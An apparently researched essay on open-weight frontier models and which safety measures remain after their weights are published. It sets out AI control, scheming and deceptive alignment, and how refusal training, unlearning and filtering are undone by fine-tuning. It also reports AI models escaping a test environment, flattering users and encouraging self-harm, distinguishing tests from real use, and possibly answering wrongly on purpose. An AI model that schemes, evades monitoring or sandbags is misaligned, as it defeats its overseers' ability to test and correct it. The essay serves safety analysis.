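# Open-weight transformatively powerful AI: which safety options remain after release

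## Open weights, AI control and what publication takes away

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and together they hold what it has learned. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can refuse a request, change the model or end the service. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control over downloaded copies, because they run without any connection to the developer.

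AI control means preventing unacceptable harm from an AI even if the AI is trying to cause it. For a closed model, the developer can do much of this work. Once the weights are published, whoever runs a copy is responsible for controlling it, and some of those people will take no precautions or will want the AI to cause harm. How much safety remains at that point matters most for models powerful enough to change the course of AI development.

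### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" overstates how open these models are, though many people use it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing such models, divides an advanced model into training data, code and weights, and observes that developers often advertise a release as open when they have shared only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also expects an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Initiative asks for.

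The weights matter most for safety because anyone who has them can run the model and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on new examples to change its behaviour. Without the training data, outsiders find it harder to check how the developer built the model, but they can still use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore treat publication of the weights alone as an open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release.

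The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of central control. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need the parameters themselves. An organisation with sensitive data can keep it on its own machines, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model to it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News gives the example of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, which used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models misclassified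 the work as an attack. Days after the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

### Control, alignment and scheming

Alignment means shaping an AI's aims so that it does not try to cause harm. Control means limiting the harm an AI can do, whether or not alignment has succeeded. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write software. An aligned agent would not want to hide a flaw in the code. To limit the damage if the agent does want to, the company has a second system monitor the agent's actions, denies the agent permission to deploy its own code, and has a person review changes before they take effect. The company can then get useful work from an AI it does not trust.

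Such precautions are most needed against scheming, an AI's hidden pursuit of aims its operators would reject while it appears to cooperate. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against scheming, since a scheming model would also behave well in tests. Tse and colleagues use a related term, deceptive alignment, for a model that forms a harmful intent internally while its visible output stays compliant. They want developers to disclose whether their monitoring covers the model's full chain of reasoning or only its final answer, and they warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

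The developer of a closed model can keep looking for flaws after launch, whereas any flaw that testing misses in an open model is released with every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the scientific evidence, lists the ability to evade monitoring among the flaws that downstream developers can inherit from open weights.

Publication's effect on the risk of losing control to an AI is less clear than its effect on the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open and closed models differ in loss-of-control risk, so they leave it off their list of risks that open weights worsen. Z.AI has a commercial stake in that judgement, but the larger limitation is that evidence from existing systems is a poor guide to much stronger ones.

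Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI control, made this argument in 2024 about stronger models. It concerns "transformatively powerful" AI, meaning AI capable enough to substantially change the risk from later AIs, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. An AI that could do this for a careful laboratory could presumably speed up dangerous research for somebody else. The threshold is defined by effects in the world, not by a benchmark score, so informed people can disagree about whether a given model has crossed it.

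### How far open models trail

If open models trailed closed ones by a decade, all this could wait. They trail by months.

In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI describes it in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* as its most capable open-weight model in its size class. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French developer Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 the same week. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came out earlier in the year.

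The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the frontier on some tasks but not others. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes a table comparing models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi scores 65.7 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2. On Program Bench, another coding test in the same table, Kimi scores 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scores 65.0. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions with them go, drew on more than 17,500 sessions and placed Kimi first among open models and thirteenth overall. That ranking is the better guide to everyday use, because developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks.

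The best closed models also improved within days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new closed flagships released between 9 and 18 November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Kimi had scored 70.0 per cent with tools and Opus 5.5 had scored 67.7. Anthropic reported 74.2 for Fable 5.2 less than a week after Kimi's weights came out. The Kimi and Fable scores both come from the vendors, so the comparison is rough.

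Measuring the lag as a single number requires a common scale and a rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and it averaged four months. This rule favours open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

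Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scores 151.6 on the index, while GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, scores 153.7. These scores are close enough that K2.6 may count as level with GPT-5.2 under the generous rule, but it cannot under the strict one. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6, scores 159.4. Over the whole period, the leading open model scored an average of 8 points below the leading closed one (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

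Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and a model without enough public results gets no score, so the index does not reflect a lead that exists only inside a laboratory.

Newer figures do not change the estimate much. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reports a gap of five points on the index on 1 September 2026. That is narrower than the spring average, but a single day's gap depends on who released a model most recently. Mozilla's own estimate of the lag, based on how long a task models can complete, is about 4.4 months. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news aggregator. Epoch AI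 found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no clear sign that open models are catching up. The lag can differ for particular skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Defenders can thus reasonably expect four to six months of preparation time between a capability appearing in closed models and its appearing in open ones. Applying this estimate to transformatively powerful AI also assumes that the trend holds at that level and that some developer still chooses to publish. Publication is not guaranteed. Alibaba, whose Qwen series includes some of the most widely used open models, kept its new Qwen4-Max closed in November.

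### What the developer gives up, measure by measure

Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model for about two weeks. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot offered it through its own service from 23 October and published the weights in early November. During those two weeks, the company could have applied every measure in the table to every user. It can still apply them on its own service, but users who dislike them can now use the model elsewhere.

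In the table, a host is a company or platform that distributes the weights or runs the model for others, and an operator is whoever runs a copy and decides what it may do.

| Measure | What it needs | Closed model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Requests that pass through machines where someone can record and review them | Developer | Host, for its own customers; operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
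| Input and output filters | A screening system that the user cannot switch off | Developer | Host or operator, by choice; the developer can only supply the filter |
| Identity checks | A gate that every user must pass | Developer | Host, at download or at use; nobody for copies that people pass on |
| Account bans | An account without which the model is out of reach | Developer | Host, on its own service only |
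| Patches | The power to replace the version in use | Developer, for all users at once | Developer can publish a new version; each host and operator decides whether to adopt it |
| Withdrawal | Every copy in the hands of one party | Developer | Host can stop offering the model; operator can delete its own copy; nobody can recall the rest |

Many other safeguards depend on monitoring. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, a discovery CBS News attributes in part to the closed system on which Claude runs. The company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer cannot observe such use when people run public weights on their own systems. Tse and colleagues point to indirect signals that remain, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services and altered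 versions on public platforms, but concede that these do not fully replace the lost monitoring. The loss also affects policy, because the costs and benefits of a release are hard to weigh when nobody can track its spread and uses, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Filters are easy to publish along with a model, and Casper and colleagues consider doing so very valuable. They also make clear that anyone who runs the model can run it without them. A published filter therefore helps those who want one. It guards against accidents, deters unsophisticated misusers and gives businesses a starting point for their own protections.

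In one respect, closed models differ from open ones only in degree. Customers have also overridden the safeguards of closed models that they were allowed to fine-tune, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A provider that sees every request may still know little about what a business customer does with the answers.

Identity checks let a closed developer offer one model on different terms to different people. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin reports that Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. A public release reaches everybody on the same terms. Hosts can still check their own customers, and a developer can use its licence to keep some control over hosts. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a separate agreement from any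 company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year. Moonshot could write safety conditions into that agreement, but the requirement depends on revenue, which has little to do with risk, and it doesn't cover smaller hosts or private operators. Restrictions on use also tend to get lost when people modify a model and upload it again, according to Tse and colleagues.

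An account ban is less effective the more alternatives the banned user has. The size of the largest models limits those alternatives. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which IT之家 considers practically out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Many people who are free to download such a model will therefore use it through a host, which can monitor and filter their use and ban them. This protection weakens as more organisations buy suitable hardware, and it never covered smaller models.

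Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases to show how patching and withdrawal differ between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering, and outside testers also found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version for users of the service. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Had testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have offered a corrected version and asked people to switch. Careful users would have switched, but a patch that removes a dangerous ability doesn't stop people who want that ability, because they keep the old copy.

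The nearest substitute for withdrawing a model is delisting it from platforms such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Delisting makes copies harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. It does not remove copies people have already downloaded, and it does little to stop anyone determined enough to look elsewhere.

### Control belongs to a deployment

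Most entries in the table's last column begin with a host or an operator, so whether a model is under control depends on who is running that copy. Control consists of the arrangements around the weights file: who monitors the model's actions, what it has permission to access, and which decisions need a person's approval. A bank may run Kimi K3.1 Pro with all of these arrangements in place while someone else runs it with none. Tse and colleagues make a related point about risk in general, that a change in the deployment environment can alter a model's risk profile while its capabilities stay the same.

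Closed models also vary between deployments, and a business can give a closed agent far too much freedom. But the developer's monitoring and filters still apply whatever the business does. A model with public weights has no such developer safeguards guaranteed to stay in place, so what happens depends on the operator.

A careful operator assumes the model might be scheming and runs it with monitoring, limited permissions and human review. For this operator, an open model can be about as controllable as a closed one, and in some ways more so, because the operator can inspect its internals.

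Careless operators mean no harm but take few or no precautions. They might connect the model to important systems, leave it running and look only at the results. Such deployments give a scheming model the chance to act. Carelessness can also damage safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Yet careless operators are the people default protections can help, because they have no reason to remove a filter that comes with the model.

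AI control protects an operator from an AI, so it doesn't help when the operator wants to cause harm. The danger then is that the model follows instructions, not that it schemes. Only something outside the deployment can help: a host that refuses service, a shortage of computing power or another necessary resource, or defences at the target.

A user's skill is separate from their intent. Tse and colleagues sort users by skill, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. A capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it. The number of malicious operators with an unprotected model therefore does not depend on how many of them could produce one themselves.

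### The argument of 2024

Greenblatt set out his argument in an online discussion of AI control, in reply to Nathan Helm-Burger, who also writes on AI safety. Helm-Burger regarded control as an important part of any strategy. But because open-weight models leave so few options for control, he held that they become catastrophically dangerous at a much lower level of capability than closed ones. Greenblatt largely agreed. Once transformatively powerful weights are public, he wrote, control is unlikely to suffice, and on his most pessimistic assumptions he put the chance of catastrophe at about 80 per cent. He also thought that measures related to control would still improve the odds. His case comes down to these premises:

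1. With the weights public, nobody can realistically rule out a small to moderate number of arbitrarily bad actions. An arbitrarily bad action is the worst thing one copy of the AI could do with the resources its operator gives it, with no safeguard in the way. The motive may be the operator's or that of a scheming AI.
2. The offence-defence balance, the cost of causing a harm compared with the cost of preventing or containing it, decides whether that number of actions is catastrophic. If a few cheap actions can kill on a vast scale, the situation is dire unless society can restrict something else that the attacker needs, such as access to laboratories.
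3. Running an AI takes computing power. If a fairly small number of reasonable actors hold most of it and control their own AIs, the remaining AIs cannot carry out an unlimited number of bad actions.
4. The same scarcity might stop rogue people or rogue AIs from quickly setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever more capable successors at great speed. It might also prevent the worst cyberattacks, if those depend on scale. The delay would give others time to improve the situation.
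5. Actors who control their AIs can use them for work that would otherwise be too dangerous.
6. Control methods that are easy to use can spread well beyond those actors, and the law might require them.
7. People can pool evidence from many deployments to find out whether the model is scheming, and can take countermeasures if it is.

Greenblatt added the caveat that even if the AI is not scheming, the situation could become unrecoverable if the offence-defence balance is unfavourable and society has too little time to adapt.

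Helm-Burger accepted most of this but raised two objections. He believed that attackers in biology already have such an advantage that one ill-intentioned person with modest funds could cause a global catastrophe. He also expected that a single server with eight graphics processors could fine-tune and run a dangerous model, which would be too little hardware for any monitoring scheme he had heard proposed to cover.

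Greenblatt conceded much of the second point. He guessed that for models of realistic size (0.1 to 100 trillion parameters), nobody can prevent a small amount of fine-tuning and use by a competent adversary, though he saw some hope near the top of that range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion, is far from the top. Helm-Burger concluded that if a model might be dangerous in private hands, the time to intervene is before anyone publishes the weights.

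## Safeguards trained into the weights

A developer can train safeguards into a model's weights before publishing it. Unlike a published filter, these safeguards come with every copy and last until somebody retrains the model. They are the only protection from the developer that reaches every operator, including careless and hostile ones.

Developers have four main ways to train safeguards into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model already has. Tamper-resistant training tries to make either of these safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before the model learns from it.

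All four can fail. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the safeguards, counted in training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples) or in tokens (the word fragments that make up a text).

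### Refusal training and unlearning

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict vast amounts of text. Later, in refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This offers real protection against people who can only send the model prompts, but the model still contains the knowledge it was trained not to share.

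Refusals are therefore fragile in an open model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A little more training can bring a hidden ability back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

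Unlearning is more ambitious because it targets the model's dangerous knowledge. In circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, training aims to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text while pushing it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on questions about dangerous biology. It lowered the model's scores about as much as data filtering did and barely reduced its general ability. But when they trained the model further on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, the safeguard rapidly became ineffective. In practice, unlearning therefore seems to suppress knowledge more than erase it. A business that adapts such a model to its own documents might remove the protection without knowing it.

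### Tamper-resistant training

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to solve this problem by preparing the model for tampering in advance. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard. During training it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks how well the safeguard has held, and adjusts the original weights so that it will hold better next time. In simplified form, the method looks for the weights θ that minimise

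a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

In this formula, attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and T is a penalty that grows as the safeguard fails. E is the average over many kinds of attack. R is a penalty for lost general ability. Without this penalty, the method could succeed by ruining the model. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two penalties.

The choice of T mattered greatly. When the researchers maximized the attacker's prediction errors, the model learned to obstruct the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material eventually made it resist the simulated attack throughout.

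Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and found that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, far more than the 12 other safeguards they compared it with. They assumed an attacker with limited resources, who might fine-tune for 500 steps. They excluded anyone able to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since that attacker could train an unprotected model instead.

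Later tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is delicate and takes a lot of computing power, and because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's language less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that, with current methods, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo tamper-resistant fine-tuning in general. The 2024 result showed that a safeguard could survive the attacks its designers had thought of, but other people found different attacks.

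### Deep Ignorance

Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford asked what happens if the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to train the model on the subject, which should take much more work than recovering material a model has already learned.

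Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models differed in what the researchers had removed from that text. They aimed to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about virology, genetics and laboratory technique that are related to biological weapons but harmless enough to use in a public test.

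The filter began with a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on such subjects. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, and the rest went into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the total in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

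Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. In the multiple-choice format, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking.

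The researchers then trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, which lasted more than ten times as long as it did in models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

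O'Brien and colleagues detected no overall loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much text, much of it harmless, could have effects that standard tests miss.

It is unclear how much protection resistance to 10,000 steps provides. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the models' original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more, but they think good training material may be the real obstacle. The benchmark and its accompanying harmless documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good it would have to be.

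Filtering failed most clearly when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to read and use them. Circuit breaking did better on this test, which is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. Every combination they tried failed when testers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

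The experiment's conditions also favoured filtering. The models were small, handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The filter's key terms came from the same collection of documents that the researchers later used for the attack, and the test covered the same field, so the filter closely matched the test. A developer worried about real weapons must first decide what counts as dangerous, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left aside.

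### The contrary result from gpt-oss

The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and others found the filtering applied to gpt-oss ineffective when they tested the worst the models could do after hostile fine-tuning. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper, the first two names on the paper by Casper and colleagues, also led the Deep Ignorance study, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the failure.

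The two results may conflict because the filter missed too much. Another possibility, which Casper and colleagues leave open, is that larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. The subject may also matter, since they judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much effort they put into filtering, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

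The UK AI Security Institute still ranks curating training data among the two most important techniques for managing risks from open models. The institute helped produce Deep Ignorance, so its endorsement isn't fully independent, but it also cites work at Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones. It adds that no current technique gives a hard guarantee. The evidence so far supports filtering as the most durable of the four safeguards, but doesn't show that a developer can rely on it in a large model.

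### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In autumn 2026, the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot AI applied a version of this idea to models more than a hundred times larger. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that November that the companies reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools for cyberattacks.

The weights of both models are public. Tencent (2026) promised Hy4's weights when it launched the model on 4 November, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that they came out on 20 November. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, and its licence permits modification and commercial use. Tencent also supplied resources for fine-tuning, as is normal for an open release, so a safeguard that cannot survive fine-tuning may not last long even among well-meaning users.

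According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5 per cent. If these figures are right, the measures reduced the model's hacking ability, but the released model keeps most of that ability and still outperforms its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid advancing the overall frontier of cyber capability with an open release. A model can meet that aim and still give users of open weights more offensive ability than they had before.

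Moonshot also intervened later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber material from mid-training, which follows most of pretraining, and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the two models' descriptions that K3.1 Pro has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3. If so, the new model retains whatever K3 learned about attacks in pretraining. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found depended on the model never having learned the subject, so it may not extend to Kimi. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how much ability would return with further training.

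Tencent restricted cyber training to defensive material. *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, a report on ITHome (IT之家), says the company excluded material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking into systems. It kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Defenders need these demonstrations to decide what to fix, but writing them takes a skill close to exploiting flaws, which Tencent wanted to leave out.

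Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious offensive risk. Sunil and Baptista report for Reuters, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, that the company also concluded the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Neither report gives scores with and without the filtering, so the size of the reduction is unclear. On 3 September, Tencent had announced the open release of an earlier preview of Hy4 with the same number of parameters. If the preview lacked the new limits, people who want the unrestricted abilities already have a close substitute.

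By late November, no outside laboratory appeared to have published a test of either reduction. Ding and Anderson mention a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Kimi model broke out of its testing environment, but that model was the predecessor, K3. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can measure what the new models can do and how easily the missing abilities can be restored, but they cannot check the drop from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent unless Moonshot also shares the unfiltered version, which would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

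Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk. That seems true of both releases. They show that large developers will accept some loss of capability for safety, which was far from obvious a year earlier, but how much safety they gained is unknown.

### Can a transformative model remain ignorant?

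Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the knowledge that makes the model useful, as may be the case with biology. For example, an AI could become transformatively powerful by speeding up AI safety research, which requires programming and machine learning but very little virology. In principle, a developer could release such a model with large gaps in its knowledge of pathogens.

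Cyber ability is harder to separate. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same understanding as finding it to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open problems for data filtering. Moonshot's result fits this concern, since removing the cyber material while keeping general programming skill lowered the score on its test by less than ten points. An AI that can do research on other AIs will have to be an excellent programmer, so it will probably retain a good deal of offensive ability whatever training data its developer leaves out.

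Even where the knowledge is separable, the model may be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the AI, so the AI adds little. This holds for their test, which used questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, but it is much less convincing for a stronger model. A novice who downloads a hundred technical papers still can't do much with them, whereas an AI with the skills of a good researcher could compare them, notice what is missing and explain the result. Whether the information was in the training data therefore matters less as models get better at using what they find.

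A powerful model might also infer knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues write that language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of it, and they consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from filtered data. Deep Ignorance provides little evidence on this question because its 6.9-billion-parameter models could not do original research, whereas Greenblatt's argument concerns models that can.

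How quickly such a model could fill a gap in its knowledge would depend on the field. In software, it can test an idea on a computer and see immediately whether it works. Much of biology depends on slow laboratory experiments whose results nobody can deduce by reasoning alone, so gaps there should last longer, at least for unpublished findings. Filtering could therefore still delay misuse of a transformative model and make it harder, more so in biology than in cybersecurity, but it would be unwise to count on it to prevent a determined operator from ever getting dangerous help.

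### If the model itself is scheming

The research so far assumes a hostile person and a model that would otherwise follow instructions. Most of these safeguards do little against a model that is itself scheming.

Refusal training governs how a model responds to requests. A scheming model would be following its own plan, which nobody requested, and could refuse every dangerous prompt to appear trustworthy. Tamper-resistant training protects the weights from later changes, but the hidden aims would already be there at release. Such training could even do harm if it made all of a model's behaviour resistant to retraining, because a careful operator who discovered a bad aim would find it harder to remove. The methods tested so far protect less of a model's behaviour than that.

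Missing knowledge is more useful, because it limits what a model can do whatever its motives. Researchers in AI control look for this kind of protection. A scheming model that knows nothing about pathogens cannot use them against anyone until it learns about them, and an operator can make that difficult by restricting its internet access. Filtering training data is therefore more useful when the operator is careful, since a careless one may connect the model to a search engine.

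Evidence from related behaviors suggests that filtering training data may not keep a model from scheming. When other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on propensities. In their account, scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents will lack it. A propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without specific examples. They did not test this hypothesis on scheming, but scheming looks much more like a propensity than a body of facts.

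A developer might instead leave text about how operators test and monitor AI systems out of the training data, so that a scheming model would be worse at evading tests and monitoring. But a transformative AI that is supposed to speed up safety research needs to understand these methods.

Tampering tests have one use against scheming, which is to check whether a model really lacks dangerous knowledge. A scheming model could deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, so a low score alone proves little. Keeping this up through extensive further training on the subject would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that if many different attempts fail to bring out an ability, this is strong evidence that the model lacks it. A developer can run such tests before release, while it can still keep the weights private. The published accounts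 of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro mention no such tests.

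## Why a small number of arbitrarily bad actions cannot be ruled out

Training can make a published model harder to misuse, but no known method guarantees that every copy stays harmless. Greenblatt starts from this limit, writing that once the weights of a transformatively powerful AI are public, people realistically can't rule out a small to moderate number of arbitrarily bad actions. The rest of his argument depends on how small that number is and on who or what is behind them.

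### What the premise claims

An action is arbitrarily bad when no safeguard limits it, although it is still limited by the model's abilities and by the hardware, money, accounts and equipment that its operator provides. A copy on a machine with no internet connection can cause harm only through the person who reads its answers, while a copy that runs a company's servers can act directly. An "action" is best read as a whole project, such as a cyberattack from the first search for a target to the final damage, rather than a single command.

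Greenblatt gave no figure for "small to moderate". He contrasted it with an unlimited number of bad actions, which he thought a shortage of computing power could prevent. The phrase therefore covers anything from one attempt to as many as people or AIs can make with the hardware that careful actors do not hold. The premise concerns only whether a person or AI makes an attempt, not whether the attempt succeeds, which depends on the offence-defence balance.

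Testing rarely provides enough confidence to rule out a small number of arbitrarily bad actions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that Anthropic, after extensive tests of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer with such doubts about a closed model can at least monitor how people use it.

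Greenblatt named two possible sources of bad actions. One is a person who wants to cause harm and has a copy of the AI that obeys. The other is a scheming AI pursuing its own aims, whose operator may be decent but careless.

His probabilities, which are rough guesses, suggest how much each source worried him. He put the chance of humans losing control or more than a billion people dying at about 80 per cent, assuming that the AI was scheming and that alignment techniques were no better than in 2024. He still put it at about 20 per cent if a breakthrough let anyone easily avoid serious misalignment, so that a published AI did what its operators wanted.

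### How many malicious operators to expect

Suppose that 100,000 operators run the model, that each decides independently what to do with it, and that one in 10,000 is malicious. The expected number of malicious operators is 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10. The chance that there are none at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. The actual number would fall between 4 and 17 more than 97 per cent of the time, which is a fair picture of "small to moderate".

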